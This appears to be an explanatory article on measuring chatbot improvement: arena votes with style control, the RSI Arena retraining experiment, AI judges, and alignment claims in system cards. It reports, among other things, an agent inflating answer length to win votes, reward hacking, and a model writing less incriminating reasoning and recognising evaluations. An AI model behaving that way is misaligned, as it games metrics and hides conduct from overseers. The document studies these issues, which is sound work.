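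The benchmarks also test different skills from those most voters ask for. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite letter learns little about a model's mathematics. Given this mismatch, the raw correlation of about 0.7 is fairly high. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft that uses LMArena votes, likewise finds that a model's perceived quality correlates strongly with its benchmark results. According to Caoui, people's tastes differ mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. A single style coefficient averages over those differences too.

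The comparison leaves out the most interesting models. Only 38 of the 116 models have a match in the Epoch index, and they don't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, whose places on the public leaderboard changed most, or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Control may still correct a few extreme cases and do nothing useful for the rest.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's and found that formatting control slightly improved the match. The correlation rose from 0.792 to 0.800 with LMArena's raw ranking and from 0.768 to 0.808 with its style-controlled ranking, though the margins for these increases again include zero. Full control lowered both correlations. This bears on AlpacaEval's length correction, because the main evidence for it was that it brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. On compar:IA, formatting control seems to bring the ranking closer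 to LMArena's but does not bring it closer to tests of capability.

A correlation over 38 models from many companies tests gains only indirectly. A direct test would check whether controlling for style and length brings the gap on the arena between an old model and its successor closer to the difference in their abilities. The study has no such test, but two Google models on the public leaderboard allow a rough comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch index, almost 15 points above the older and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. On compar:IA, the older model ranked ten places higher on raw votes and 15 places higher after control for length and formatting.

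## RSI Arena, where models were retrained on user votes

Huang and colleagues come closer to that direct test than the French study does, because they measured ten models and their successors with both votes and benchmarks. In RSI Arena, their October 2026 experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chat model, received the votes people had cast on it, and trained a second version. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better AI systems, though here each agent trained a small separate model, not itself.

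### How the experiment worked

Each agent was a frontier model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, working with tools on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs. All ten started from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A base model has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit for running the agent itself to turn the base model into an assistant. The agents chose the training data, wrote the training code and picked the final version themselves. They were instructed to make the best model they could and told that its evaluators would include people.

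After the first round of voting, each agent received records of the battles its own model had played, which numbered between 213 and 276 per model. The records included the prompts, both answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. The accompanying description did not mention that longer answers tended to win. The agents then had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to train a second version before a new round of voting.

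The first and second versions were never matched in a battle, but NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own chat version of the same base model, took part unchanged in both rounds. According to NVIDIA (2026), it has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and is best suited to long-running agent work. LMSYS adds that NVIDIA trained it to imitate a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and to work with popular agent software, so it was not built mainly to win chat votes.

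The reference model also competed with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, although NVIDIA recommends leaving it on. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it scores 33% without reasoning and 75% with it. Matching this reference is therefore easier than matching NVIDIA's model at its best. This hardly affects the measurement of gains, as long as the reference is the same both times.

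### The ten gains

Each gap in the table below is a model's rating minus NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the same round. Huang and colleagues published the ratings and the controlled gaps. The raw gaps, gains and surviving shares are calculated from those figures. The surviving share is the controlled gain divided by the raw gain, and it is omitted where the raw gain is negative or too small.

| Model trained by | Raw gap, round 1 → 2 | Raw gain | Controlled gap, round 1 → 2 | Controlled gain | Surviving share |
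|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −386 → −81 | +305 | −207 → −35 | +172 | 56% |
| Step 5 Preview | −246 → −155 | +91 | −160 → −62 | +98 | 108% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −199 → −102 | +97 | −92 → −24 | +68 | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −269 → −214 | +55 | −156 → −96 | +60 | 109% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −215 → −167 | +48 | −113 → −68 | +45 | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | −139 → −132 | +7 | −56 → −46 | +10 | – |
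| GLM-5.3 | −118 → −133 | −15 | −70 → −61 | +9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | −21 → −93 | −72 | +1 → +7 | +6 | – |
| Kimi K3 | −220 → −205 | +15 | −112 → −125 | −13 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −190 → −191 | −1 | −69 → −83 | −14 | – |

Style control moved eight of the ten models closer to the reference. The average gain fell from 53 points to 44, so about five sixths of it survived. The median gain after control was 28 points.

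These averages are much less certain than they look, because the ratings rest on only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. Huang and colleagues left out battles in which the models could search the web. NVIDIA Instruct has the widest 95% interval of any model in the first round, from 990 to 1,200 around a controlled rating of 1,094. Every gap uses that rating, so an error in it shifts all ten gains together, and the eight gains out of ten are not independent results. If NVIDIA Instruct's first-round rating were 40 points too high by chance, every true gain would be 40 points smaller and only five of the ten models would have gained anything.

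If the errors in the ratings are independent, the margin of error on each controlled gain is roughly plus or minus 130 to 140 points. Only the DeepSeek-trained model's gain exceeds its margin, and only slightly. That model also improved when compared with the other nine agents' models instead of the reference. Its controlled rating was 115 points below their average in the first round and 27 points above it in the second.

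The weakest models of the first round tended to gain the most, and chance alone would produce part of this pattern. A model with an unlucky first round usually does better in the next, even if nothing about it has changed. Judging by the published intervals, sampling error makes up just under a fifth of the variation in the agents' first-round ratings, so a model 100 points below average would gain about 20 points by chance. This can explain only a small part of the DeepSeek-trained model's gain, but it matters more for smaller gains, such as the Gemini-trained model's 45 points.

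### What the control removed

The DeepSeek-trained model's answers changed more than any other model's. Their median length in the arena rose from 61 tokens, or about 45 words, to 508. (Huang and colleagues also give the first version's median as 473 characters, which would normally be about 100 tokens, so the two figures may come from different sets of answers.) The model's raw gain of 305 points means voters would pick the second version over the first about 85% of the time. With the controls, the gain is 172 points, which means they would pick it 73% of the time if both versions wrote in the same style.

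The MiniMax-trained model is a milder case. Its median answer grew by about a third, from 342 tokens to 460, and control removed 29 of its 97 points.

Controlling for style and length had the opposite effect on the Astra-trained model's result. GPT-6 Astra had listed "often verbose" among the first version's limitations. For the second version, it wrote 76 corrected answers to prompts from the model's battles and trained the model on them. The median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The model's score fell 72 points on raw votes but rose 6 points after control. The update looks like a failure on raw votes, but after control the model appears to have held its position while writing much less.

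After the second round closed, Huang and colleagues ran a few more hours of voting among the three models with the highest raw ratings. NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. The Astra-trained model's 7-point lead after style control therefore depends on a style correction of 100 points, and the data do not show whether voters would have been indifferent between two answers of equal length.

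Across all ten models, raw gains closely follow changes in length. Ranking the models by the percentage change in their median answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by raw gain, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. For controlled gains, the correlation falls to 0.60. Both figures are calculated from the published medians and ratings. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so it is unclear whether length still affected the controlled gains.

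One possible reason for a remaining connection is that the two rounds used different style coefficients. In the first round, list items had the largest coefficient (0.29), followed by bold passages (0.22) and length (0.17). In the second, length had a coefficient of 0.39 and bold passages had no effect. The voters and their questions may have differed this much between rounds. The team's checks rejected 23% of the votes in the first round's ordinary battles and 9% in the second's, which suggests that conditions differed. Alternatively, the first round's imprecise estimate for length may have been too low.

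The difference matters most for the DeepSeek-trained model because its first answers were so short. Suppose the true length coefficient was 0.39 in both rounds, a typical opponent wrote 400 tokens, and the normalised length difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. The correction for the first version's short answers would then have been 70 to 95 points larger. The controlled gain would fall from 172 points to between about 77 and 102, and the surviving share would fall from 56% to between a quarter and a third, so 56% is one plausible figure in a wide range. This calculation leaves the formatting coefficients unchanged, though they would probably shrink if the regression gave more weight to length.

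### What the surviving gain consisted of

A model that answers in 45 words is often not much use, because that may be enough for a date or a definition but is seldom enough for a good analysis. When Huang and colleagues had a language model sort the first round's prompts, 18% asked for analysis, 15% for an explanation and 12% for advice. About a fifth of the first DeepSeek-trained model's answers had fewer than 150 characters, or about one sentence.

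Some of the 133 points that control removed from this model's gain probably reflected better answers. The single length coefficient was estimated mostly from models that wrote answers of several hundred tokens, so the regression cannot capture that going from 61 tokens to 300 may turn a fragment into an answer, while going from 300 to 500 may add little.

Some of the 172 points that remained may not reflect better answers, because the agents were looking for whatever won votes. One agent concluded from its battles that length was "the only lever", then changed its model's system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. Huang and colleagues do not name this agent in their discussion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an obvious candidate. It tuned its model's system prompt and repeated the winning answers from its battles 60 times in the training data, and its model's answers became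 eight times as long. However, other agents also changed how much their models wrote.

Another agent chose its prompts and checkpoints with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer. The agent's own measurements showed that the reward model agreed with the votes about as well as a rule that picks the longer answer. An agent that relies on such a reward model could easily train a chatbot to write longer answers and count the change as an improvement.

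According to their records, the agents also fixed incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that broke off early. Users would welcome all of these fixes, and much of their effect would be included in the gain that remains after a regression controls for length and markdown.

The Step-trained model is the best evidence that something besides length improved. Its median answer barely changed, from 326 tokens to 322, yet it gained 91 points raw and 98 controlled. However, its shortest answers may have grown longer without moving the median. In the first round, 24% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. If the second version replaced many of these with answers of 100 or 200 tokens, voters would see far fewer very short answers, but the median would stay the same. The gain could also be due to chance, since the margin of error is more than 130 points.

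It is also unclear how much the votes contributed. The agents received extra training time along with the votes, and no group received the extra time alone. The closest comparison is MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which happened not to train on its battles. It trained its second version on its own answers to public chat prompts and mathematics problems, though it could still have used the votes to decide what to change. Its controlled gain of 68 points was the third largest.

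Four of the other agents trained their models directly on the preferred answers from their battles, and these models gained 85 points on average after control. Another four trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with the voters' choice as the better one, and their models gained 7 points on average. This difference is weak evidence for the first method, because three of its four models had started with the lowest controlled ratings of all, so they had the most room to improve and were the most likely to have been unlucky at first. Each agent also ran only once, and another random seed might have produced a noticeably different model.

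### Votes against benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also tested both versions of every model on 20 benchmarks. They measure capability on a scale where the untrained base model is 0% and NVIDIA Instruct is 100%. A model's overall progress is its median on this scale over 12 capability benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents, instruction following and chat. The table compares the change in this median, in percentage points, with the controlled gain in votes. The last column shows a safety score, which is discussed below.

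| Model trained by | Median answer, tokens | Controlled gain | Change in benchmark progress | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +172 | +4 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +98 | +1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | +68 | −18 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | +60 | +3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | +45 | +3 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
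| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | +10 | −1 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | +9 | −2 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +6 | +11 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −13 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −14 | +4 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

(The figure for Grok 4.7's benchmark progress is calculated from its individual scores.)

The model that gained most in votes gained 4 points of benchmark progress, while the Astra-trained model, which gained most on benchmarks, gained almost nothing in controlled votes. Huang and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.19 between the vote and benchmark changes. With only ten models, that is consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one, so the study found no connection but can't rule one out.

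Control does not seem to have made the gains match the benchmarks better, as it should have if style effects in the raw gains had hidden real improvement. The correlation for the raw gains, calculated from the rounded changes in the table, is about −0.15, practically the same as for the controlled gains, although ten noisy gains could not reveal a small benefit. In the French study, formatting control also did not improve the match with capability tests.

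The Astra-trained model is an exception. It was the worst of the ten updates by raw votes, but its benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%, the best result of the experiment. The gain came mainly from better instruction following, while its knowledge and programming scores slipped a little. The controlled rating at least does not show a loss.

For the DeepSeek-trained model, the median changed little, but scores on some individual tests changed more. On LiveCodeBench, which runs the model's programs to see whether they work, it went from solving 26 of 175 problems to solving 47, an improvement that longer prose cannot produce. Its scores on a second programming test and on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. The model probably did become more capable in some respects, but nothing in its benchmark results is on the scale of its 172-point gain in votes.

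Answer format explains part of the MiniMax-trained model's 18-point loss. GPQA Diamond, the science test, accepts an answer only if the last line begins with "Answer:". The first version of the model left out that line in 80 of 1,584 answers and the second in 1,435, so the GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%. Somebody chatting with the model wouldn't notice the missing line. But restoring the old GPQA score would raise the model's median progress only from 39% to about 46%, still below the original 57%. Its IFBench score also fell, from 25.0% to 16.3%.

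Benchmark scores matched votes more closely on which models were good than on which had improved. The correlation between benchmark progress and the controlled ratings was 0.72 in the first round and 0.30 in the second. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that most benchmarks test one skill with a fixed answer format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions. For example, the Muse-trained model was by far the best at competition mathematics in the first round, scoring 67% on a 2026 contest where NVIDIA Instruct scored 22%, because it reasoned at great length before answering. In the arena, that reasoning was hidden from voters, and in 8.6% of its answers it used up the whole token limit, so the site had to ask again for a final answer.

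### An AI judge that ranks well but misses the gains

WildBench was the benchmark that best matched the votes. In it, an AI judge, here OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rates answers to 1,022 prompts from real users on a scale from 1 to 10. WildBench scores had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings in the first round and 0.79 in the second. Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge, had a correlation of 0.85 in the first round.

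The two WildBench figures are not quite comparable, because the first is based on raw ratings and the second on controlled ones. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation with raw ratings falls from 0.95 to about 0.7, and the correlation with controlled ratings falls from 0.88 to 0.79. Either way, an AI judge without any vote data ranks ten unfamiliar models in nearly the same order as people do, which is useful for anyone who needs a quick ranking and cannot wait for votes.

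WildBench is much less useful for measuring gains. Changes in the models' WildBench scores correlate only weakly with their gains in votes, at about 0.3 for controlled gains and 0.1 for raw gains. (These figures also come from the published scores.) The DeepSeek-trained model improved by 10 points on WildBench, far more than any other, and the judge and the voters agree that it improved most. The other models' WildBench scores mostly changed by a point or two, with no clear relation to the votes. The Step- and MiniMax-trained models, which had the second- and third-largest controlled gains, both fell slightly on WildBench.

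The low correlation is partly statistical. The ten first-round models differed by 21 points on WildBench, so even a noisy score could rank them. Two versions of the same model usually differed by much less, and the votes add a large error of their own, so even quite a good judge could show a low correlation here. Still, a high correlation with human voters across many models, the usual argument for trusting an automatic judge, doesn't guarantee that the judge can detect whether a new version of a model is better than the old one.

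### Safety

The agents' task did not mention safety, but Huang and colleagues tested for it with four benchmarks. One of them, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests. An AI judge scores how much useful help a model gives with them, from 0 for none to 100. NVIDIA Instruct scores 1.0.

The MiniMax-trained model's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, while its rating rose by 97 points, or 68 after control for length and formatting. The second version scored higher than the untrained base model, at 16.9, mostly because the base model seldom gives a coherent answer. Voters showed no sign of minding the change, probably because they had not noticed it. People who ask about mathematics or cooking do not usually test whether a chatbot will refuse to help with a crime. Control for length and formatting could not have exposed the change either, because a harmful answer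 can have any length.

This was the one agent that did not train on its votes, so votes did not directly teach it to be harmful. The second version trained on the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, with verifiable mathematics in the last round. The loss of refusals may have been a side effect of further training that nobody checked for safety.

Safety also did not generally get worse as ratings rose. Of the five models with the largest controlled gains, three gave less harmful help than before, one stayed at zero, and only the MiniMax-trained model got worse. The DeepSeek-trained model improved from 12.2 to 1.2, even though its new system prompt told it never to refuse a harmless request. But it became riskier on FORTRESS, a second test of harmful answers, going from 32.4 to 38.0. The other sharp decline was in the MiMo-trained model, which lost 14 controlled points. Its accuracy on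 BBQ, a set of questions that invite social stereotypes, fell from 84.7% to 56.5% because it more often picked a person when the question gave no grounds for choosing anyone.

The MiniMax-trained model also had the largest improvement on MASK, which measures whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie. Its score rose from 63.0 to 79.3. Its accuracy on BBQ fell from 82.4% to 56.9%, but the scoring program could not read a choice in 1,877 of its 5,000 answers, so at least part of the drop came from another formatting failure.

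## Alignment gains scored by AI judges

In RSI Arena, an AI judge ranked ten models in nearly the same order as human voters but mostly failed to identify which of them had improved. Developers also use AI judges to measure alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A higher score often serves as evidence that a new model is more helpful, honest or safe than the one before. One way to check this is to give both models questions with known answers, so that nobody's taste affects the score.

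In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran this check on small models of the time. They were worried that researchers had started relying on AI judges alone. Of the 19 published training methods and datasets they list, eight were evaluated only by AI judges in the main text of their papers, and seven of those eight came out in 2024.

### How SOS-Bench works

The researchers combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (for "substance over style"), which has 152,380 questions in three groups. The counts below add up the sizes of the individual tests.

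| Group | Questions | Contents | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | Exams, mathematics, coding and reasoning puzzles | Honesty |
| Instruction following | 740 | Requests with checkable requirements | Helpfulness |
| Safety | 129,090 | Harmful requests, stereotypes, toxic text and hazardous knowledge | Harmlessness |

In 2021, Anthropic researchers set out helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as goals for AI assistants. Feuer and colleagues propose that one model is better aligned than another if it does better on all three.

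Knowledge is a weak measure of honesty because a model that knows the truth can still lie, though Feuer and colleagues are right that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. BBQ questions about social stereotypes make up 45% of the safety score if every question counts equally, as the paper's description suggests. The score also includes a test of hazardous knowledge that treats wrong answers as safe, so a model that knows less can score higher on safety even as its knowledge score falls.

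### What preference training changed

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. They first fine-tune it on sample answers, then train it on pairs of answers so that it writes more like the preferred one in each pair. The models before and after the second stage are a good successor pair because they have the same size and base model.

Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after this second stage, each trained on a different public dataset in the first stage (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat). The second stage always used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The AI judge's scores come from Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. All scores are percentages.

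| Starting model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Win rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The win rate rose for all three models. In log-odds, the Tulu and Magpie models gained the same amount, equivalent to about 200 points on Arena's scale, and the UltraChat model gained about 80.

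The other columns barely reflect the gains with the judge. Knowledge fell by 1 to 2 points in every model, more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following are well within the margin of error, which is wide because that group has so few questions. Safety improved by 5 points for Magpie and by less than 1 point for the other two, so some of Magpie's gain with the judge may reflect a safer model. But Tulu gained just as much with almost no change in safety, which means win rates alone can't show whether a model became safer.

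A second comparison kept the UltraChat model and changed the method of preference training. Of the five methods, the one with the highest win rate (IPO, 15.7%) left the model with the lowest knowledge score, 21.3%. The method with the highest knowledge score (ORPO, 23.6%) had the second-lowest win rate, 11.5%, and also the lowest safety score. No method improved on the starting model in everything. (The paper gives two different starting win rates for the UltraChat model, 9.2% and 4.4%, so these results don't combine with the table above.)

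More data in the first stage helped on all three groups of SOS-Bench, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that did not follow the pattern.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the preferences of AI judges do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single preference dataset, and they cite earlier work that found a loss of knowledge only in small models. Three of them helped to create LiveBench, a benchmark with fixed answers, so they were hardly neutral about which kind of test is better. They also used Arena-Hard's standard settings, which don't adjust win rates for length or formatting. Adjusting for these might have removed much of the gains, but we can't tell from the study whether the remaining gains would have matched SOS-Bench scores any better.

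### How judges weighed style against facts

To find out what the judges were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions. They told the judge to compare the two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict, and not to favour longer answers. They then measured how closely the scores for each criterion followed the overall scores across a set of models, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

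| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

A judge writes all its marks in one reply, so it may form a general impression of an answer and then give marks to match. That could explain why the correlation in the first row is so close to 1, so the row doesn't prove that the judges picked winners by their style. Correctness also follows the overall score closely. Safety has a lower correlation partly because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

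"Style" also means something different here from what Arena's regression counts. The instructions defined it as varied, creative and friendly writing, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. The judges don't seem to have applied that definition. The paper prints an answer from the top-scoring model, Magpie after preference training. The answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", goes through five bold headings full of lists and ends by wishing the user good luck. The user had asked for a "dqa chatbot" to answer questions from files, which almost certainly meant document question answering, but the model interpreted "dqa" as data quality assurance.

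A second experiment is better evidence, because it altered the answers themselves. The researchers put one factual error into each of the Magpie model's answers, for example by changing "always" to "never". The model's score fell by 13%. It fell by 8% when GPT-4o mini rewrote the original answers with a smaller vocabulary, by 63% when GPT-4o mini shortened them, and by 96% when it made them sarcastic.

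These percentages don't show how much weight a judge gives facts relative to tone, because the changes to the answers differed so much in extent. In the printed example, the error affects one line among dozens, while the sarcasm runs through the whole answer. The shortened version also leaves out some explanation, so part of that loss may be deserved. Still, a judge that takes off only 13% when every answer contains a planted error is a poor measure of honesty.

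### The case for judges

The best objection to all this is that Arena-Hard was designed to predict human votes and does so well. In Feuer and colleagues' data on eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with those of HELM, a collection of standard tests from Stanford. AlpacaEval's match with Chatbot Arena's ranking was even closer, as was WildBench's match with the first votes in RSI Arena. If the goal is to predict people's preferences, a weaker match with LiveBench and HELM doesn't show that the judge is flawed.

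This is convincing for claims about popularity with voters. It doesn't support a claim that a model has become safer or more truthful, because voters often can't tell whether it has. One model in RSI Arena gained votes while it became far more willing to help with harmful requests. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, votes correlated more strongly with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68) than the judge did, but with only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

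Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, turn the objection into a statistical method. They write a judge's score as

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × features of the answer

where the features can include length, formatting or sentiment. A γ of zero for length means that length doesn't push the judge's score away from what human preference predicts. With a small number of human ratings, the method estimates both coefficients and corrects the judge. It improved agreement with human ratings for six AI judges.

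Maia Polo and colleagues argue that any correction should be relative to human preferences, because removing a feature that both people and judges value could make their ratings differ more. That rule is right for predicting votes but wrong for measuring honesty, since a preference for long answers that people and judges share would still affect the score.

### Larger preference models rely less on length

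The models SOS-Bench compares date from 2024, as do most of the judges. Later work suggests that some of the judges' weaknesses shrink with scale. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, studied preference models (also called reward models) that they built partly to train chatbots.

They trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the better answer was the one with more net upvotes. They then tested the models on three kinds of data:

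- On answers with planted errors or well-written but irrelevant text, models of every size improved steadily with more training.
- On questions with a known correct answer, the largest model improved across the board and the smallest on none of the tests.
- On pairs labelled by people's or GPT-4's preferences, more training brought no steady improvement.

Length helps to explain the third result. Early in training, a model picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising, so most of the training went into learning to recognise good short answers. Models' choices tended to correlate less with length as data and model size increased, but they still correlated with it more than the human votes did.

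Wang and colleagues then added Arena's four style features to the preference models' scores. This makes the predictions more accurate if the labels reward length more than the preference model does. For Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, the benefit grew as the models got larger and trained for longer. For labels from trained annotators who followed written guidelines, adding the features made little difference. Test labels from casual voters or another AI judge will therefore make a preference model that learns to ignore length look worse than it is.

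In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each prompt and a preference model chose the best. As the preference model's training went on, it chose shorter answers. AlpacaEval's raw win rates followed length so closely that preference models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters scored almost the same. With length control, the larger model was clearly ahead. Arena-Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, favoured the larger model with or without control.

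This comparison supports style control. The controlled scores, like the objective tests, rank the larger model higher, while AlpacaEval's raw scores obscure its advantage. But it is only one comparison, and the French study and RSI Arena found no sign that control brings scores closer to tests of ability. Even after control, preference data brought no steady improvement on the subjective tests, and Wang and colleagues suspect that other tastes, such as emotional or cultural ones, also play a part.

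The choice of judge also affected when progress seemed to stop. Scores for the largest model peaked on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs but kept rising on Arena-Hard until 10 million.

### Grading a preference and grading an act

All the judges so far either pick the better answer or rate how good an answer is, so anything about an answer can influence the result, including its length and tone. A different kind of grader checks whether the model did something specific, such as explaining how to make a weapon or deleting files without permission. Style should affect these results less, because adding headings to an answer doesn't change what the model did.

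Style and length can still affect safety scores. Some graders, such as StrongREJECT, rate harmful help on a scale, and they may rate a long, well-organised answer to a dangerous request as more useful to a criminal than a short one with the same facts. A new model that writes longer answers would then seem less safe than its predecessor, while a preference judge would give it a higher score. A grader can also mistake an apologetic opening for a refusal when the rest of the answer complies. Style and length are least likely to distort scores for acts that leave a trace outside the text, such as a deleted file, because a program can check for them.

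### Anthropic's automated audit

Developers now report both kinds of grade in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on the company's "automated behavioral audit". Opus 5 scored better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, as well as Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes how such an audit works. People write roughly 1,150 scenarios, and an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions based on them. The investigator plays the user, invents the results of tools and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on about 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty and character.

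This mixes the two kinds of grading. Whether a model helped with a crime depends on what it did, but a score for its character depends much more on how it expresses itself.

A Claude model might grade other Claude models leniently. Anthropic tested for this by telling graders that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether their scores rose. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

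That is reassuring about labels, but a grader could still prefer Claude's writing style without being told who wrote the text. In a comparison between two Claude models, a general bias towards Claude would mostly cancel out. A bias towards the newer model could still distort the result, for example if that model writes more like the grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so they may agree with one another because they share assumptions.

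Anthropic also looks at specific acts. For Mythos Preview, *Section 4a* summarises evidence that includes case studies of destructive actions and of reward hacking during training, in which a model gets a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Writing style should affect this evidence less than it affects a score for character. The table of contents of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card also lists evidence from outside the audit, including reports from people who tried the model and automated monitoring of its use inside the company.

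### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more weight to the model's actions. It reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Other tests grade an agent's actions as well as its final response. When an attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, the score depends on whether an answer "could meaningfully facilitate harmful requests".

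Wording affects scores more directly in OpenAI's tests of harmless requests, which check for needless refusals and for excessive or judgmental caveats. A model can score better by changing its tone, but these tests are supposed to measure tone.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not compare new scores with those in older cards. Comparing Arena scores from two different fits has the same problem. To address it, OpenAI prints new scores for the older models next to Astra's.

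The choice of prompts biases the comparison against older models. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects older models to score lower. If Astra and Sol were equally safe but failed on different prompts, a test made of Sol's failures would still show Astra far ahead. The tests with adaptive attackers are fairer because the attackers adjust to each model, and Astra improved on those tests too.

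OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers that reasoning as well as the actions. If a similar monitor produced the flags in the Codex simulation, some of the drop in flags could be due to Astra writing down less incriminating information, even if it behaved no better. This is the closest thing to a style effect in the grading of actions, and a regression that controls for length and markdown would not remove it.

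A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes the outside evaluator Apollo as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra was more often aware of being evaluated. OpenAI's card mentions this limitation next to the claim that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter version on its website, repeats the claim but omits the limitation.

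The table sorts the main measures by what they grade. The last column is an inference from the descriptions of the tests.

| Measure | What it grades | How wording could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's behavioural audit | Simulated conversations, on about 30 dimensions | Directly for character, less for harmful acts |
| Anthropic's case studies of destructive actions | What the model did | Probably very little |
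| OpenAI's Codex simulation | Misaligned behaviour during coding tasks | Through the written reasoning, if the monitor reads it |
| OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak tests | Whether an answer gives real harmful help | Detailed answers may look more harmful |
| OpenAI's tests of harmless requests | Refusals and needless caveats | Directly, and by design |

Events outside these tests can also change a developer's risk estimate. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

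## What style control removes and what it misses

In RSI Arena, 56% of the DeepSeek-trained model's gain survived style control. The regression removes everything that tends to come with length and markdown, which can include better answers, and leaves in the effects of every other kind of presentation. A surviving share can therefore be lower or higher than the share of the gain that came from better answers, and sometimes the votes don't contain enough information to tell which.

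### When better answers are longer

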